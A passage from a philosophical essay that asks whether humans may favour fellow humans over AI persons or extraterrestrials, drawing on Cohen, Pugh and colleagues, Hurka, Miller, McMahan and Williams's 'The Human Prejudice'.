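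One of their starting points is an essay by the political philosopher G. A. Cohen, published after his death. Cohen defends a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something more valuable could take its place. The bias has two forms. In particular valuing, a person cares about an existing valuable thing beyond the amount of value in it. Suppose builders could put up a more beautiful Great Pyramid, but only by demolishing the old one. Someone who values the existing pyramid in this way has a reason to refuse. In personal valuing, a person cares about a thing because of its relation to them, even if it has little value of its own. A family keeps a rickety dining table because a dead relative built it, or because of the conversations they have had around it.

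Cohen thought both forms apply to human beings. People have a reason to preserve humans because humans are valuable creatures, and also because "they are us". He would not have wanted genetic engineers to remove all of humanity's bad traits, even envy, partly because those traits are part of the whole that people cherish.

Cohen did not discuss AI succession, but his argument bears more directly on it than on enhancement. Suppose AI systems would live happier and wiser lives than human beings, but could have the planet only if humans died out. A person who thinks like Cohen can object without claiming that humans are better. The two forms of valuing support different objections, however. If human beings are like the pyramid, everybody has a reason to preserve them, including the AI systems, just as a Dane has a reason to preserve a monument in Egypt. That reason is agent-neutral and has nothing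 to do with loyalty. If human beings are like the table, only those with the right relation to them have a reason to preserve them, which is much closer to what a patriot feels.

Pugh and colleagues point out that the bias has limits. Cohen conceded that a large enough gain in value can justify the loss of something that people are right to mourn. Critics also suspect that he has merely turned the familiar human preference for leaving things as they are into a principle. His conservatism also doesn't favor humans in particular. Once AI persons exist, they too are existing things of value, and the same bias would count against scrapping them for a better model. Particular valuing doesn't help with a rescue either, since the human and the non-human in danger both already exist.

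### Two burning buildings

Pugh and colleagues look for a firmer basis in the ethics of partiality. A rescuer may save his brother over two strangers, but he could not justify saving one person over two on the grounds that the one was a fellow man or shared his skin colour. So a defence of partiality towards a group has to show what is valuable about belonging to it.

They reject a test from the philosopher John Cottingham, under which a form of partiality is acceptable if it belongs in most plausible plans for human flourishing. Cottingham says racial partiality fails the test because the evidence suggests that people have better chances to flourish without it. But racism would have passed if the evidence had suggested the opposite. They prefer to say that a relationship must be valuable in itself, whatever its effects, so they still have to explain why being a fellow human is such a relationship.

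Bernard Williams had argued that people rush to help on simply hearing that human beings are trapped in a burning building. Savulescu changes the example so that the human beings inside are permanently unconscious. The urge to send every available fire engine is then much weaker, which suggests that what moved people in the first place was the thought of persons in danger. The chapter adds two cases that separate being human from being a person:

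- A permanently unconscious human being is in one room of a burning building, and a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the capacities of a person is in another. The rescuer can save only one.
- The building is the same, but the human being is a person as well.

In the case of the unconscious human, Pugh and colleagues think the rescuer has a duty to save the extraterrestrial. They say the rescuer's reason comes directly from the extraterrestrial's own value, not from partiality towards fellow persons, and would be the same for a rescuer of any kind. Pugh and colleagues find it plausible that a human rescuer may choose the human when both are persons. They conclude that any reason for this preference must come from the rescuer's relationship to the human, since the two are equal in themselves.

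They find that relationship in a shared past. Human beings developed the capacities that make them persons over a long biological and cultural history. Chimpanzees share the earlier parts of that history, but only humans share the part in which those capacities appeared and people began to use them. They agree with McMahan that mere membership in a species would be hard to see as morally significant.

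The appeal to a particular stretch of history matters because common descent alone would be a dangerous ground for partiality. Two Norwegians usually have more recent common ancestors than a Norwegian and a Nigerian, so a racist could say that they share more biological history. But the capacities for language and reasoning almost certainly developed before human populations spread across the world. If that is the history that counts, a Norwegian shares it equally with other Norwegians and with Nigerians.

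It is still a very different history from the one Hurka describes. The married couple brought up their children, whereas nobody set out to evolve language, and the people in whom it evolved lived tens or hundreds of thousands of years ago. For living humans, evolution is therefore more like a family inheritance than a joint achievement. The cultural part of the history fits Hurka's description better, since people did invent farming and writing, but they did so separately, in particular places.

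The case with two persons also shows less than it seems to. If two people have equal claims and only one can live, many would say that the rescuer may save either, for any reason or none. A human rescuer may then choose the human, but he may equally choose the extraterrestrial, so the permission is no evidence of a special tie. To test for such a tie, we would have to make the case for saving the extraterrestrial slightly stronger and ask whether the rescuer may still save the human.

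### A reason that ranks below the others

Pugh and colleagues think that if there is partiality for humanity, it provides only weak reasons. They suggest that what people owe to others as persons has lexical priority over it, meaning that partiality for humanity matters only when those obligations don't settle what to do. They also cite a later book by McMahan, who doubts that species membership can have this kind of value but says that, if it does, it would justify doing only "marginally more" for fellow humans.

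Giving partiality a little extra weight can lead to a different answer from ranking it lexically below the claims of persons. Suppose a rescuer has a 50 per cent chance of saving the human and a 52 per cent chance of saving the extraterrestrial. If partiality ranks below the claims of persons, he must go to the extraterrestrial, who has the better chance. If he may instead count a human life as worth one-tenth more, the human scores 0.50 × 1.1 = 0.55 against 0.52, and he may go to the human. If the extraterrestrial's chance were 60 per cent, he could no longer do so. Neither view lets him save one human and leave two equally savable extraterrestrials, because the extra weight would have to more than double the value of the human life.

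A reason with lower lexical rank would almost never change what anyone should do. It would work like the loyalty of a moderate patriot who favors compatriots only to break ties. A small extra weight would give loyalty to humankind a little more influence, and this reading fits the phrase "marginally more" at least as well.

Because these reasons are weak, they also provide only a limited case against enhancement. They could justify keeping a human trait even though changing it would be an improvement. But Savulescu has argued elsewhere, with Ingmar Persson, that it may become necessary to improve people's moral dispositions with technology, because small groups are gaining the power to destroy everyone. If so, what people owe to persons outweighs their attachment to human nature as it is. Other enhancements preserve what people value about being human. Ageing takes away memory, strength and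 sight, so slowing it would preserve more of what people value than it changed.

Pugh and colleagues offer this account tentatively. They note that Cottingham and Samuel Scheffler, who both defend partiality, doubt that it can extend to humanity. They also accept that if their account fails, the preference for humans may be no better than racism.

### Humankind on the two measures

Humankind scores oddly on Hurka's measures. People have produced immense good together. No nation could have ended smallpox or set the ozone layer on course to recover alone. The Soviet Union and the United States supplied vaccine and money for the smallpox campaign in the middle of the Cold War, while health workers in India, Ethiopia and Somalia went from house to house looking for cases. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty that protects the ozone layer, which is now recovering.

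Most pairs of people, however, hardly interact at all. A Bolivian miner and a Latvian schoolteacher will never meet, vote in the same election or help fund the same hospital. They may both have stopped using spray cans that damage the ozone layer, but neither did it with the other in mind.

It is more plausible that the amount of good a group has done is multiplied by the amount of interaction among its members than that enough good can make up for any lack of interaction. A great deal of good with very little interaction may then still give a group only a weak claim to loyalty. Otherwise, humankind would have a stronger claim than any nation, and nations a stronger claim than most families, simply because bigger groups do more good, which can't be right.

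We must still decide how much of the good counts towards the tie between two particular people. One way is to divide it equally among all the pairs in the group. A group of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, which is 10 for a family of five, about 50 trillion for a country of ten million, and about 32 quintillion for a world of eight billion. Humankind would have to produce about 640,000 times as much good as that country to give each pair the same share. The other way is to treat some goods as indivisible. Everyone is safe from smallpox, for example, and nobody is less safe because others are safe too. This method is more favourable to humankind, but it means crediting the miner and the schoolteacher with a joint achievement to which neither may have contributed anything.

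The problem is worse because most people now alive were born after the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. They benefit from the eradication, which may be grounds for gratitude, but they took no part in it. Nations have the same problem with their revolutions, but they have a better answer to it. A Portuguese citizen born in 1990 helps to keep the democracy going each time she votes, whereas hardly anyone has to do anything to keep smallpox away.

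A shared history of doing good therefore ties some people together across borders, a few of them closely. An epidemiologist in Atlanta and a vaccinator in Bihar who spent three years tracking the same outbreaks have a stronger claim on each other than either has on most compatriots. But these ties form between people who have worked together, so they are spread unevenly across humanity. Such a history gives two humans picked at random at most a faint reason to be partial to each other. People may also come to have more of this kind of history with some AI systems than with most other humans.

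### Whether shared wrongs cancel the claim

Much of human history is a record of wrongdoing, which on Hurka's account, unlike MacIntyre's, cannot strengthen loyalty. But many of the worst wrongs were not things that humankind did together. Slave traders and the people they sold, though all human, had no joint enterprise, and they did not endure slavery together, since one side inflicted it on the other. This history gives a victim no reason to favour the trader over a non-human person who never harmed her, but it does not weaken the ties among the victims.

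Humankind's treatment of animals may be a wrong that most people do share. People kill more than 80 billion land animals for food each year, and the trade in feed, meat and equipment links farmers and shoppers on every inhabited continent. If this is a serious wrong, far more people have taken part in it than took part in the campaign against smallpox.

One could subtract the harm from the good, but the result would depend on how to weigh a chicken's suffering against a child's life. If it were negative, two doctors who had saved thousands of patients together would lose part of their tie because of what strangers did in slaughterhouses. McMahan instead suggests a threshold, so that a group forfeits any claim to partiality only if it is "conspicuously unworthy of allegiance". This suits an organisation such as the SS, whose members joined it and served its purposes, but it is harder to apply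 to eight billion people who did not choose to be human and have no common purpose.

It seems better to consider the good and the bad in a shared history separately. Imagine a couple who brought up three children well and also ran a fraud for years. Each may still nurse the other through an illness before helping a stranger, because they raised the children together. But their history of fraud gives neither any reason to help the other keep the money. Similarly, past cooperation against disease might give human beings some reason to favour one another when medicine is scarce, but it would give them no reason to defend slaughterhouses together if AI persons asked for them to be closed.

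## Miller: the nation as an ethical community

A nurse in Porto pays taxes that buy insulin for a retired fisherman in Faro. She will never meet him, and a fisherman in Agadir may need insulin more. On Hurka's account, she may favour the man in Faro because the Portuguese have done good together. David Miller, a political philosopher at Oxford, objects to this account in *Nationalism*, his 2025 entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He argues that Hurka's examples, such as public health care and the rule of law, are benefits that a nation brings about, whereas much of what a family creates is good in itself. He thinks the intrinsic value must instead lie in taking part in a community that spans generations and produces such benefits.

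Miller separates the duties that make a nation an ethical community from those of citizenship. The nurse owes her fellow taxpayers her share because she gains when they pay theirs. But that doesn't explain why the Portuguese may run such a scheme among themselves, or why it should give some people far more than they will ever put in. Miller thinks a shared national identity explains both.

### What makes a nation

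In *On Nationality* (1995), Miller gives five features that together distinguish a nation from other groups. Føllesdal, in *The Future Soul of Europe*, quotes the list, which comes to this:

- The members believe that they belong together and are committed to one another.
- The community extends through history.
- It is active, so it does things and takes decisions as a body.
- It has a homeland.
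- A distinct public culture marks it off from other communities.

The commitment has to be mutual. Nils Holtug, a critic of Miller's, thinks it would be obscene to ask two children in danger for their nationality before deciding which to help. In *A Response to Miller on Nationality and Global Equality*, Miller suspects Holtug of treating nationality as a set of shared tastes. If being Swedish meant only a love of pickled herring and IKEA furniture, it would be bizarre to save someone for being Swedish. But a Swede who pulls another Swede out of the water first is acting on a commitment, and she would expect him to do the same for her.

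Public culture means shared understandings about political institutions, principles and social norms, but not private tastes and beliefs. Millions of strangers can't pick up such a culture from one another directly, so schools and newspapers have to spread it. Miller accepts this, and for the cover of *On Nationality* he chose a picture of children in Alsace in 1918 learning to think of France rather than Germany as their homeland. He thinks such a community can be real even though its members have to imagine most of it, provided that all sections of it can debate and revise what belonging means.

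### Three tests for a tie

In *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, Brooks sets out three tests that Miller uses to decide which ties create duties, since a shared identity is not enough by itself.

The relationship must be valuable in itself. Friendship meets this condition because a friend makes your life better even if he is never of any use to you. Miller thinks nationality meets it too, since people who ignore theirs miss the chance to place their lives within "a collective project that has been handed down from generation to generation". He presents this as one good among others, such as family life and creative work, and does not call it the highest.

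The duties must also be integral to the relationship. Friendship, for example, includes a duty to help, so someone who enjoys your company but wouldn't make even a small effort to help you is not your friend.

Finally, the tie must not rest on injustice. Members of a criminal gang or the Ku Klux Klan may be devoted to one another, but Miller denies that their devotion creates duties. He distinguishes such groups, which are unjust by nature, from families and nations, which are valuable but can act unjustly. How much members may do for one another at outsiders' expense is a further question.

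### Trust and the welfare state

Miller also values national solidarity for its role in supporting democracy and the welfare state. In a democracy, people who lose an election have to obey laws they voted against, and in a welfare state, the better-off have to support strangers. He thinks people do both more willingly when they see one another as compatriots.

Føllesdal reconstructs the argument about welfare in terms of trust. Many people will pay their share if they are confident that others are paying, but not if they suspect the others of cheating. Suppose that such a person scores 3 if everyone pays, 2 if she cheats while the others pay, 1 if everyone cheats and 0 if she pays while the others cheat. If she thinks the others will pay with probability *p*, her expected score is 3*p* for paying and 1 + *p* for cheating, so she does better by paying only if *p* is more than one half. If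 Miller is right, a shared identity raises *p*. That would not change the behaviour of a free rider who scores 3 for cheating while others pay and only 2 for paying along with them. He does better by cheating whatever he expects of the others, so the state needs penalties to make him pay.

Føllesdal agrees that trust matters but doubts that it has to come from nationality. Taxpayers may only need to know that others are committed to the scheme and accept the reasons for it, and people from different cultures could share that much. Miller replies that political principles alone do not motivate people enough. He also thinks they would give citizens no reason to resist being absorbed by another state with the same principles. He describes the evidence so far as mixed on whether national identity increases trust or support for redistribution.

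Miller's point about absorption is relevant to humankind even if he is wrong about trust. If only principles such as democracy and equal rights united human beings, they would have no reason, as humans, to object to joining a state where AI persons greatly outnumbered them and respected the same principles. Anyone who thinks they would have a reason needs a view of humankind closer to Miller's view of a nation.

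### Whether humankind has the features of a nation

Miller drew up his list for nations and does not apply it to humankind, so comparing humankind with a nation goes beyond his argument. Humankind is not a nation, but it has some of the features he lists.

**Mutual belief.** Nearly everyone believes that they and others are human, but they may not think of this as belonging to anything. Joseph de Maistre, whom Owen (2025) quotes in *Whose Nationalism?*, wrote in 1797 that he had seen Frenchmen, Italians and Russians but had never met "man". Commitment is less common than belief. When Caviola and colleagues asked people to choose between a human and an extraterrestrial, just over half put the human first. If rescuers are like these people, a human in danger can expect a weaker version of what Miller's Swede expects, and only in a rare emergency. In ordinary times, rich countries spend about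 a fifth of their national income on social programmes at home and well under 1 per cent on foreign aid.

**Continuity.** Ernest Renan, the French scholar whose 1882 lecture on nations Miller discusses, thought a nation needed "a rich legacy of memories" and the will to carry it on. Humankind is much older than any nation, but age alone doesn't give it shared memories. The Covid-19 pandemic may be the first event that nearly every adult alive remembers, though people mostly remember what happened in their own country.

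A common story of humankind would probably need some invention as well. Miller allows for this more readily than MacIntyre does. In *In Defence of Nationality* (1993), he grants that national identities are inevitably partly mythical, but he still defends stories that are faithful in spirit and wrong in detail, such as the one about Paul Revere's ride. He asks that all members be able to identify with the story. He thinks the usual account of the American Revolution, as a rising of all Americans against the British, fails this test for black Americans, many of whom fought on the loyalist side. A history of humankind in which Europeans discover the other continents would fail for the same reason.

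**Collective action.** Miller thinks the members of a self-determining nation must be able to see its decisions as expressing their collective will. Humankind does worst here. Naidoo's *Strangers when we meet* quotes David Attenborough, who told BBC radio as the Paris climate talks opened in 2015 that all the people of the world had never before agreed on the solution to one problem. The talks did produce an agreement, but governments made it, and each set its own targets. The United Nations General Assembly gives Tuvalu, with about ten thousand people, the same vote as India, with 1.4 billion, and most of its resolutions are not binding.

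Humankind has a **homeland**, the Earth. Miller bases a nation's claim to territory on the work that generations have put into the land and on what the land means to them, and people have farmed, built on and named much of the Earth. But he also expects a nation to exercise jurisdiction over its homeland, and nearly two hundred states each govern their own part of the Earth. Calling the Earth ours settles no dispute while no other persons live here. The claim would start to matter if AI persons wanted land, although those who had worked on the land could make the same kind of claim.

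**A distinct public culture.** People disagree about whether law comes from God and about what governments are for. Naidoo writes that there is no neutral conception of humanity for everyone to belong to. Human rights may come closest to a common political culture, but they don't provide much of one. Føllesdal quotes the French philosopher Jacques Maritain, who in 1949 hoped only that people could agree on a list of rights even if they disagreed about the reasons for it.

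Miller's 1993 wording suits humankind better, because the last feature was then "distinct traits" and humans certainly have those. They sleep, grow old and bring up helpless children. Holtug imagined a society where newly discovered vitamins let people live for 400 years. Miller replies that these people would not simply be like us with more welfare, because their lives would differ in kind from the "human form of life" that people in every culture can recognise. AI persons who could be copied or paused would be even further from that form of life. But Miller uses the idea of a human form of life to work out what basic needs and rights all people have, not to show that those who share it should favour one another. Common traits also don't enable people to make decisions together, as a public culture does.

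### Whether it passes the tests

We can test whether a tie is valuable in itself by asking what someone would lose without it. A woman might live alone among AI persons who are kind and funny, and enjoy her work. Most of us would still think she was missing something, such as friends who had once been children and who got tired when she did. But a village of two hundred people would give her that, so she needs human company rather than membership in a community of eight billion. An astronomer who adds to records begun by Babylonian, Chinese and Arab observers may feel that she belongs to a project of the whole species. For her, humankind may be something like what Miller says a nation is, though most people's work connects them to much smaller groups.

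The duties are not integral to being human in the biological sense, since a hermit who helps nobody is as human as a surgeon. Yet a man who ignores his child is still its biological father, but we say he has failed as a father. Perhaps people who ignore the suffering of others fail as human beings in a similar way, and many people would call them inhuman. But people also call it inhuman to torture a dog, so the duty they have in mind is not one that humans owe only to one another.

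At present humankind easily passes the test about injustice, because nobody founded it to exploit anyone and it excludes no human being. If there were AI persons, whether it passed would also depend on how people treated them. Miller (2013) argues in *Justice for Earthlings* that liberty is valuable in itself for human beings because they can choose self-consciously how to live. AI persons could do the same, so by this reasoning liberty would be valuable in itself for them too. If human beings kept them in servitude, humankind would be acting unjustly, as many nations have, but it might still be a community worth belonging to, whereas a movement whose whole purpose was to keep them in servitude would be more like the Klan.

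Miller also answers an objection that critics could raise against loyalty to humankind as easily as against nationalism. Nobody chooses to be born Portuguese or human, so it seems morally arbitrary to treat anyone differently because of it. Miller replies that "morally arbitrary" has two meanings. It can mean that a person did nothing to earn a feature, or that the feature should make no difference to how others treat her. A child born with a disability did nothing to earn it, but the disability is a good reason to give her extra help. Being human may therefore matter even though nobody earns it. The reply does not show that it does matter, because some unearned features, such as being white, do not justify different treatment.

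Brooks thinks groups other than nations can pass Miller's tests. His main example is the Roman Catholic Church, whose members share an identity, run schools and missions together, and recognise duties to one another across borders. The Church has more than a billion members, so size alone does not rule humankind out. But Catholics have a creed, a common form of worship and a pope who can act in the Church's name, and humankind has nothing like these. Brooks also suggests that a profession, such as academic philosophy, could pass, and AI persons might well join one.

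### Whether belonging needs outsiders

McMahan doubts that humankind, even with better institutions, can give people the sense of belonging that a nation gives them. People who identify with a nation feel part of something larger and longer-lasting than themselves, and they take pride in its successes. He thinks this may depend on having other nations to contrast with their own. If everyone were Portuguese, being Portuguese would not distinguish anybody. National pride may also depend on believing that one's own country is better than others in some respect. McMahan adds that evolution has probably disposed people to form bounded groups, which experiments on group favouritism seem to support.

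Abizadeh (2005), in *Does Collective Identity Presuppose an Other?*, denies that a group needs outsiders. According to an argument that goes back to Hegel, I can see myself as a self only if someone I also see as a self recognises me. Abizadeh thinks it is a fallacy to apply this to groups, because even if each member needs other people, those people can belong to the same group. He concludes that a global identity faces many obstacles but is possible in principle. McMahan could agree, because he says only that such an identity is unlikely to offer what nations offer. A group may also find a contrast in its own past, as West Germans did when they defined their new republic against Nazi Germany, and humankind also has much in its past that it could reject.

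McMahan proposes what he calls complex identification, in which people identify with many overlapping groups. Someone might be a pacifist, a philosopher, a southerner, a vegetarian and a squash player, and also belong to a nation, without letting any one of these define her. She would have something in common with people on both sides of most borders. McMahan would also move some political power down to regions and some up to bodies such as the European Union, so that people could be loyal to several levels of government. He admits that solidarity within each group would weaken, which would make people less willing to die for their groups but also less willing to kill for them.

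McMahan points out that some families were once clans that held territory and fought their neighbours. Most families in Western countries no longer do either, but their members are still intensely loyal to one another. He would like nations to change in the same way. Miller has less reason to object than one might expect, because he thinks only that nationality has to matter enough to people to keep a democracy stable, not that it has to matter more than religion or family.

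Being human could be one part of a complex identity. Such an identity would strengthen loyalty to humankind against narrower loyalties but also weaken the boundary around the species. A human chess player and an AI person who train together would share chess, and perhaps a city and a political cause. Humans could still care especially about one another, as family members do, without regarding AI persons as enemies.

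### AI as the missing contrast

If belonging does require a contrast with outsiders, a visible population of AI persons might provide one. Naidoo recalls *The Day the Earth Stood Still*, a 1951 film in which a visitor from space warns the nations to live in peace or face destruction. In a 1987 speech to the United Nations, Ronald Reagan wondered how quickly the world's differences would vanish if it faced an alien threat. With AI persons, not everybody would be human, and the contrast could be part of everyday life. Patients might ask for a human doctor and defendants for a human judge.

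Contrasting humankind with AI persons would be awkward, though. Nationalists can usually find something their country does better than its neighbours, but human beings would be comparing themselves with persons more capable than them at most things. They might take pride in courage, which means more in creatures who can die only once. They might also belittle AI persons, as nationalists often belittle foreigners.

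People also might not respond as one group. McMahan cites Walzer's observation that people may adopt a national identity when they feel threatened and a more complex one when they feel secure. Fear of AI could therefore strengthen loyalty to nations, especially if Americans and Chinese each came to see some AI systems as their own and the rest as the enemy's. Covid-19 threatened everyone, yet rich countries reserved far more than their share of the first vaccines. The comparison is imperfect because a virus is not a rival people, but it gives little support to Reagan's hope.

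Some people would have good reason to resist such unity. Sabet (2021) notes in *Universal Solidarity and the Particular* that sceptics doubt whether a universal human identity is desirable, because appeals to it often overlook particular identities and experiences. For example, a farmer who has lost her land to a mining company may object to being told that she and its directors are now on the same side.

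Even if the contrast did unite people, an alliance against a rival is valuable for what it prevents, so it would fail Miller's test of being valuable in itself. McMahan similarly thinks that solidarity among victims is useful and perhaps nothing more. But a community can outgrow its original purpose. In 1579 several Dutch provinces formed a union to fight Spain. They stayed together after the war ended in 1648, and by then they had institutions and a common life that many of their people would have been sorry to lose.

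Human solidarity might develop in the same way if people cooperated on something they would want even without a rival. Governments could tax the profits of AI companies and put the money into a common fund for people anywhere who had lost their jobs to AI. If a call-centre worker in Manila and a translator in Nairobi both had a vote on how to spend it, humankind would have some of the collective action it now lacks. Each would also have to trust strangers abroad to be honest about what they needed. Unlike a joint army that existed only to keep AI persons off the land, the fund would be worth keeping even if humans and AI persons became friends.

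McMahan generally wants people to concentrate on what they have in common. He makes an exception when another group has united around an evil project, because it may then be necessary to assert the difference publicly. The exception would apply to AI systems that set out to enslave or destroy human beings, but not to AI persons who were merely stronger than humans and unlike them. Any AI persons who opposed the attack would be allies.

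## Williams: standing with one's species

MacIntyre, Hurka and Miller each set conditions a group must meet before its members may favour one another, and humankind meets them only in part. Bernard Williams sets no such conditions in his posthumous essay *The Human Prejudice* (2008). He thinks "it's a human being" is itself a reason for human beings to help someone, and needs no further justification. He also makes the move from nations to the species that the other three left to their readers, by modelling loyalty to one's species on loyalty to an ethnic or cultural group.

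### Important to us

Many Renaissance writers thought human beings were the most perfect creatures, while Luther thought them hideously fallen and unable to save themselves. Williams points out that both sides assumed that what happens to human beings matters to the universe, or at least to God. He suspects that Bertrand Russell, who wrote about how tiny and short-lived humanity is among the stars, made the same assumption, because Russell still gave human beings a place on a cosmic scale, though very near the bottom. The philosopher Frank Ramsey said that the size of the universe impressed him less than it did some of his friends.

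Williams thinks there is no scale of cosmic importance. If the universe has no point of view, there is no cosmic standard that human lives could fail to meet. They can still be important to the people who live them. So someone who puts human beings first doesn't have to claim that they matter more in absolute terms, only that they matter more to us, which Williams finds unsurprising.

Williams also defends partiality, but his position differs slightly from Goodyer's. Goodyer favours human beings while denying that they have a higher status than animals. Williams doubts that we can rank them from any standpoint outside human life. Someone who follows him would say neither that an AI person is worth less than she is nor that it is worth exactly the same.

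### A reason with nothing behind it

Critics can object that Williams says too little to justify his view. "She's one of us" sounds like something a racist might say, and if nothing supports it, favouring human beings is only a prejudice.

Williams replies that racists and sexists have seldom cited race or sex alone as a reason for discriminating. At first they felt no need to give a reason. Once they had to justify themselves, they made claims about the intelligence or character of black people or women. These claims were false and served to protect the people who made them, but they were at least the kind of thing that could be a reason for denying someone a job or a vote.

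People who favour human beings usually give no reason beyond "it's a human being". They could mention language, literature or technology, but Williams doubts that these explain why they favour humans. It is hard to see why having a literature should mean that we may eat pigs but not each other. Nor can we say that it is simply better for culture to flourish than for insects to flourish, since that would bring back the cosmic scale. Insects have diversified in ways at least as amazing as anything humans have done, and people who use insecticide do not first prove that human achievements are superior.

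He admits that favouring humans could still be a prejudice. A critic could say the prejudice goes so deep that we can't even produce bad arguments for it.

Williams illustrates the reason with a burning building, where people send help without first asking what the human beings inside are like. He uses "human being" to mean an animal of our species, and he doesn't think a fertilised egg is one yet. He repeats the philosopher Jonathan Glover's remark that a man promised a chicken dinner would have grounds for complaint if he got an omelette made of fertilised eggs.

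The philosopher Peter Singer would replace "human being" with a list of properties, such as self-awareness, rationality and autonomy, and check each individual against it. Philosophers call this view personism. Williams asks why these properties should count when being human does not. If they count because we value them, being human should count too, since we also value that. If they count because a world containing them is simply better, personists are also relying on the cosmic scale.

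This puts the two views on the same footing, but it doesn't show that both are right. People can find on reflection that they care about one thing only because of another. A man who had always valued sons above daughters might realise that he only wanted someone to take over the farm, and that his daughter would do it well.

### The observer who feels everything

Singer, a utilitarian, would say that persons matter because of what they can suffer and enjoy. Many utilitarians illustrate impartial concern with an ideal observer, an imaginary being who knows about all the world's suffering and takes it all on equally. Compared with this observer, people who care most about their relatives, compatriots or species look biased.

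Williams thinks that taking on every creature's suffering, even for a few seconds, would be an unendurable nightmare, and that anyone who really let that suffering guide her actions would destroy the planet if she could. She would also have to stop animals from hurting one another, which he thinks is a crazy idea of humanity's relationship to nature. In his view, sympathy for animals is an extension of human feeling, which is why we call it humane.

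Singer and the bioethicist Julian Savulescu object that an impartial observer would take in happiness as well as suffering, and would destroy the planet only if the suffering were greater. In *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Grau (2016) defends Williams by comparing the observer with Alyosha in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who would not agree to create a happy world if it required the torture of one child. Grau thinks that a being who felt all the world's pain might be too tormented for its pleasures to be much consolation, and that we should hesitate to take moral guidance from someone who could hardly be sane.

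But utilitarians only need to weigh suffering, and a judge can weigh two people's injuries without feeling either. Even if Williams is right that nobody could care equally about all suffering and stay sane, this gives little support to loyalty to humankind, because nobody can care equally about eight billion human beings either.

### Visitors from space

Williams sees a further difference between favoring humans over animals and racism or sexism. Humans decide how to treat animals, and animals can't argue back, so the only question that can arise is how we should treat them. A white man who thinks this is the only question about women or black people is already prejudiced. To see what would change if other questions could arise between us and another species, Williams imagines intelligent visitors from space who live by rules they understand.

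Some alien visitors might want to eat us. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that if we claim a right to eat animals because they are less clever than we are, we must grant the same right to visitors who are as much cleverer than us as we are than animals. Williams is not sure that this works even against meat-eaters, who may base their claim on how much an animal understands rather than on how much less it understands than they do. In any case, he thinks it would be crazy to debate the visitors' rights. He quotes the nineteenth-century egoist Max Stirner, who said that a tiger that attacks him is in the right, and so is he when he strikes it down.

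Williams also imagines visitors who are kind but very disgusting to us. Their faces seethe with what look like worms, and they want only to live closely with us. A philosopher might say that their kindness, unlike their looks, matters morally. Williams then supposes that they also want to peacefully make the world more disgusting by our standards, and that we could never get used to it. He leaves the reader to judge the case. Many people have felt disgust at human neighbours of another race or caste, so disgust alone is poor evidence that anyone should keep away.

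The hardest visitors to answer are reasonable, benevolent and fairly good-looking. They have run peaceful societies for much longer than we have and have learned that too much loyalty to one's species, or too much cultural independence, leads to instability and harm. They therefore propose to painlessly remove our prejudices and as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary. Williams asks whether opponents of speciesism would want us to join these visitors on principle, not merely because we could not beat them.

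### Resisters, collaborators and Basques

Williams expects human beings to split into resisters and collaborators, with the utilitarians among the collaborators. The resisters would organise under slogans such as "Defend humanity". He compares them with an ethnic or cultural group defending its identity against another group that wants to dominate or absorb it. One large difference is that humans and visitors could not intermarry and gradually become one people.

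His example is Basque separatism. When separatists ask Basques to support them, they appeal to loyalty to one's ethnic or cultural group. That loyalty is an ethical idea, although "Basque" is not, since it only identifies who someone is. In the same way, the resisters would appeal to loyalty to one's species. Williams thinks we already have this idea and use it whenever we give someone special consideration for being human. We have never had to spell it out because no other creature on Earth could use it on behalf of its own species.

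The visitors could also stand by one another out of loyalty to their own kind. They would then be acting on the same idea as the resisters, so the reason is agent-relative.

Williams also considers what arguments the collaborators could use. A Basque who favours assimilation need not rely only on arguments peculiar to Basque culture, and human collaborators could likewise appeal to principles they shared with the visitors. Those principles might not settle how two very different species should live together, in which case the two species might do best to sign a non-aggression pact and keep their distance. But if they did live together, human prejudices might violate the shared principles, and the collaborators would have to agree that humans should give up those prejudices.

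Williams then supposes that the visitors, who are fair and know our history, conclude that humans will never improve and that this part of the universe will be better off without us. He argues that a collaborator who was reluctant to agree could not be sure that her reluctance was more than another self-serving prejudice, though he doesn't claim that the visitors would be right. At that point, he writes, the only question left seems to be "Which side are you on?"

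### His reservations

Williams has doubts about group loyalty. He grants that people may reasonably dispute its value, and notes that critics often distrust it in dominant groups but approve of it, up to a point, in subordinate ones. He sees why people respect it, since it can give a life energy and a character of its own. He contrasts such a life with that of a utilitarian who travels about "turning on and off the taps of benevolence". But he says people are right to be wary of the coercive rhetoric, the lies about differences and the violence that often come with such loyalties.

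He adds that some of these faults appear in the way people express loyalty to their species. Opponents of speciesism are therefore often right about particular policies towards animals, though he thinks they misdescribe what is wrong with those policies. The warning about lies would also apply to AI. A company that profited from AI persons' labour would have a motive to insist that no machine could feel anything, just as people who enjoy fishing have a motive to believe that fish feel no pain.

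Williams ends by saying that he finds much to loathe about human beings, but not their sense of ethical identity as a species. He fears that people who want to justify every human trait to some higher authority will end up deceiving or hating themselves. Pugh and colleagues reply that wanting to improve human nature need not show hatred of what we are now. A woman who takes lessons to control her temper doesn't usually hate herself, though she might if she thought she had no right to exist until she succeeded.

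### What Singer and Savulescu object

In a reply that Grau quotes, Singer answers Williams's question by saying that he is on the side that does what is right. He counts loyalty to species as a tribal instinct, along with loyalty to country and race. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find it necessary to remove humanity, but he thinks we should accept that verdict if our removal really were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery.

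Savulescu disputes the contrast between favouring humans and racism. He points out that racists could give "he's white" as a reason without adding anything about intelligence, and that people who favour humans could offer bad rationalisations, such as that only humans have souls. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have usually worked, not how they must work, and that a contingent fact about us can still be fundamental.

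Grau is right about what Williams meant, but Savulescu's objection still holds. White nationalists today often say that they don't think other races are inferior and only want to look after their own. If they are sincere, they are appealing to group membership alone, which Williams thought racists rarely did, and that doesn't make their position any better. So the lack of any further reason can't be what makes favouring humans acceptable.

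Savulescu's version of the fire, with permanently unconscious human beings inside, suggests that rescuers respond mainly to the thought of persons in danger, but it doesn't show that being human counts for nothing. Pugh and colleagues mention that some people would still send some help to the unconscious humans, and hold only that being a person matters vastly more. If one room held a permanently unconscious woman and another a permanently unconscious dog, most firefighters would surely go to the woman. Concern for her family might explain part of that choice, but probably not all of it.

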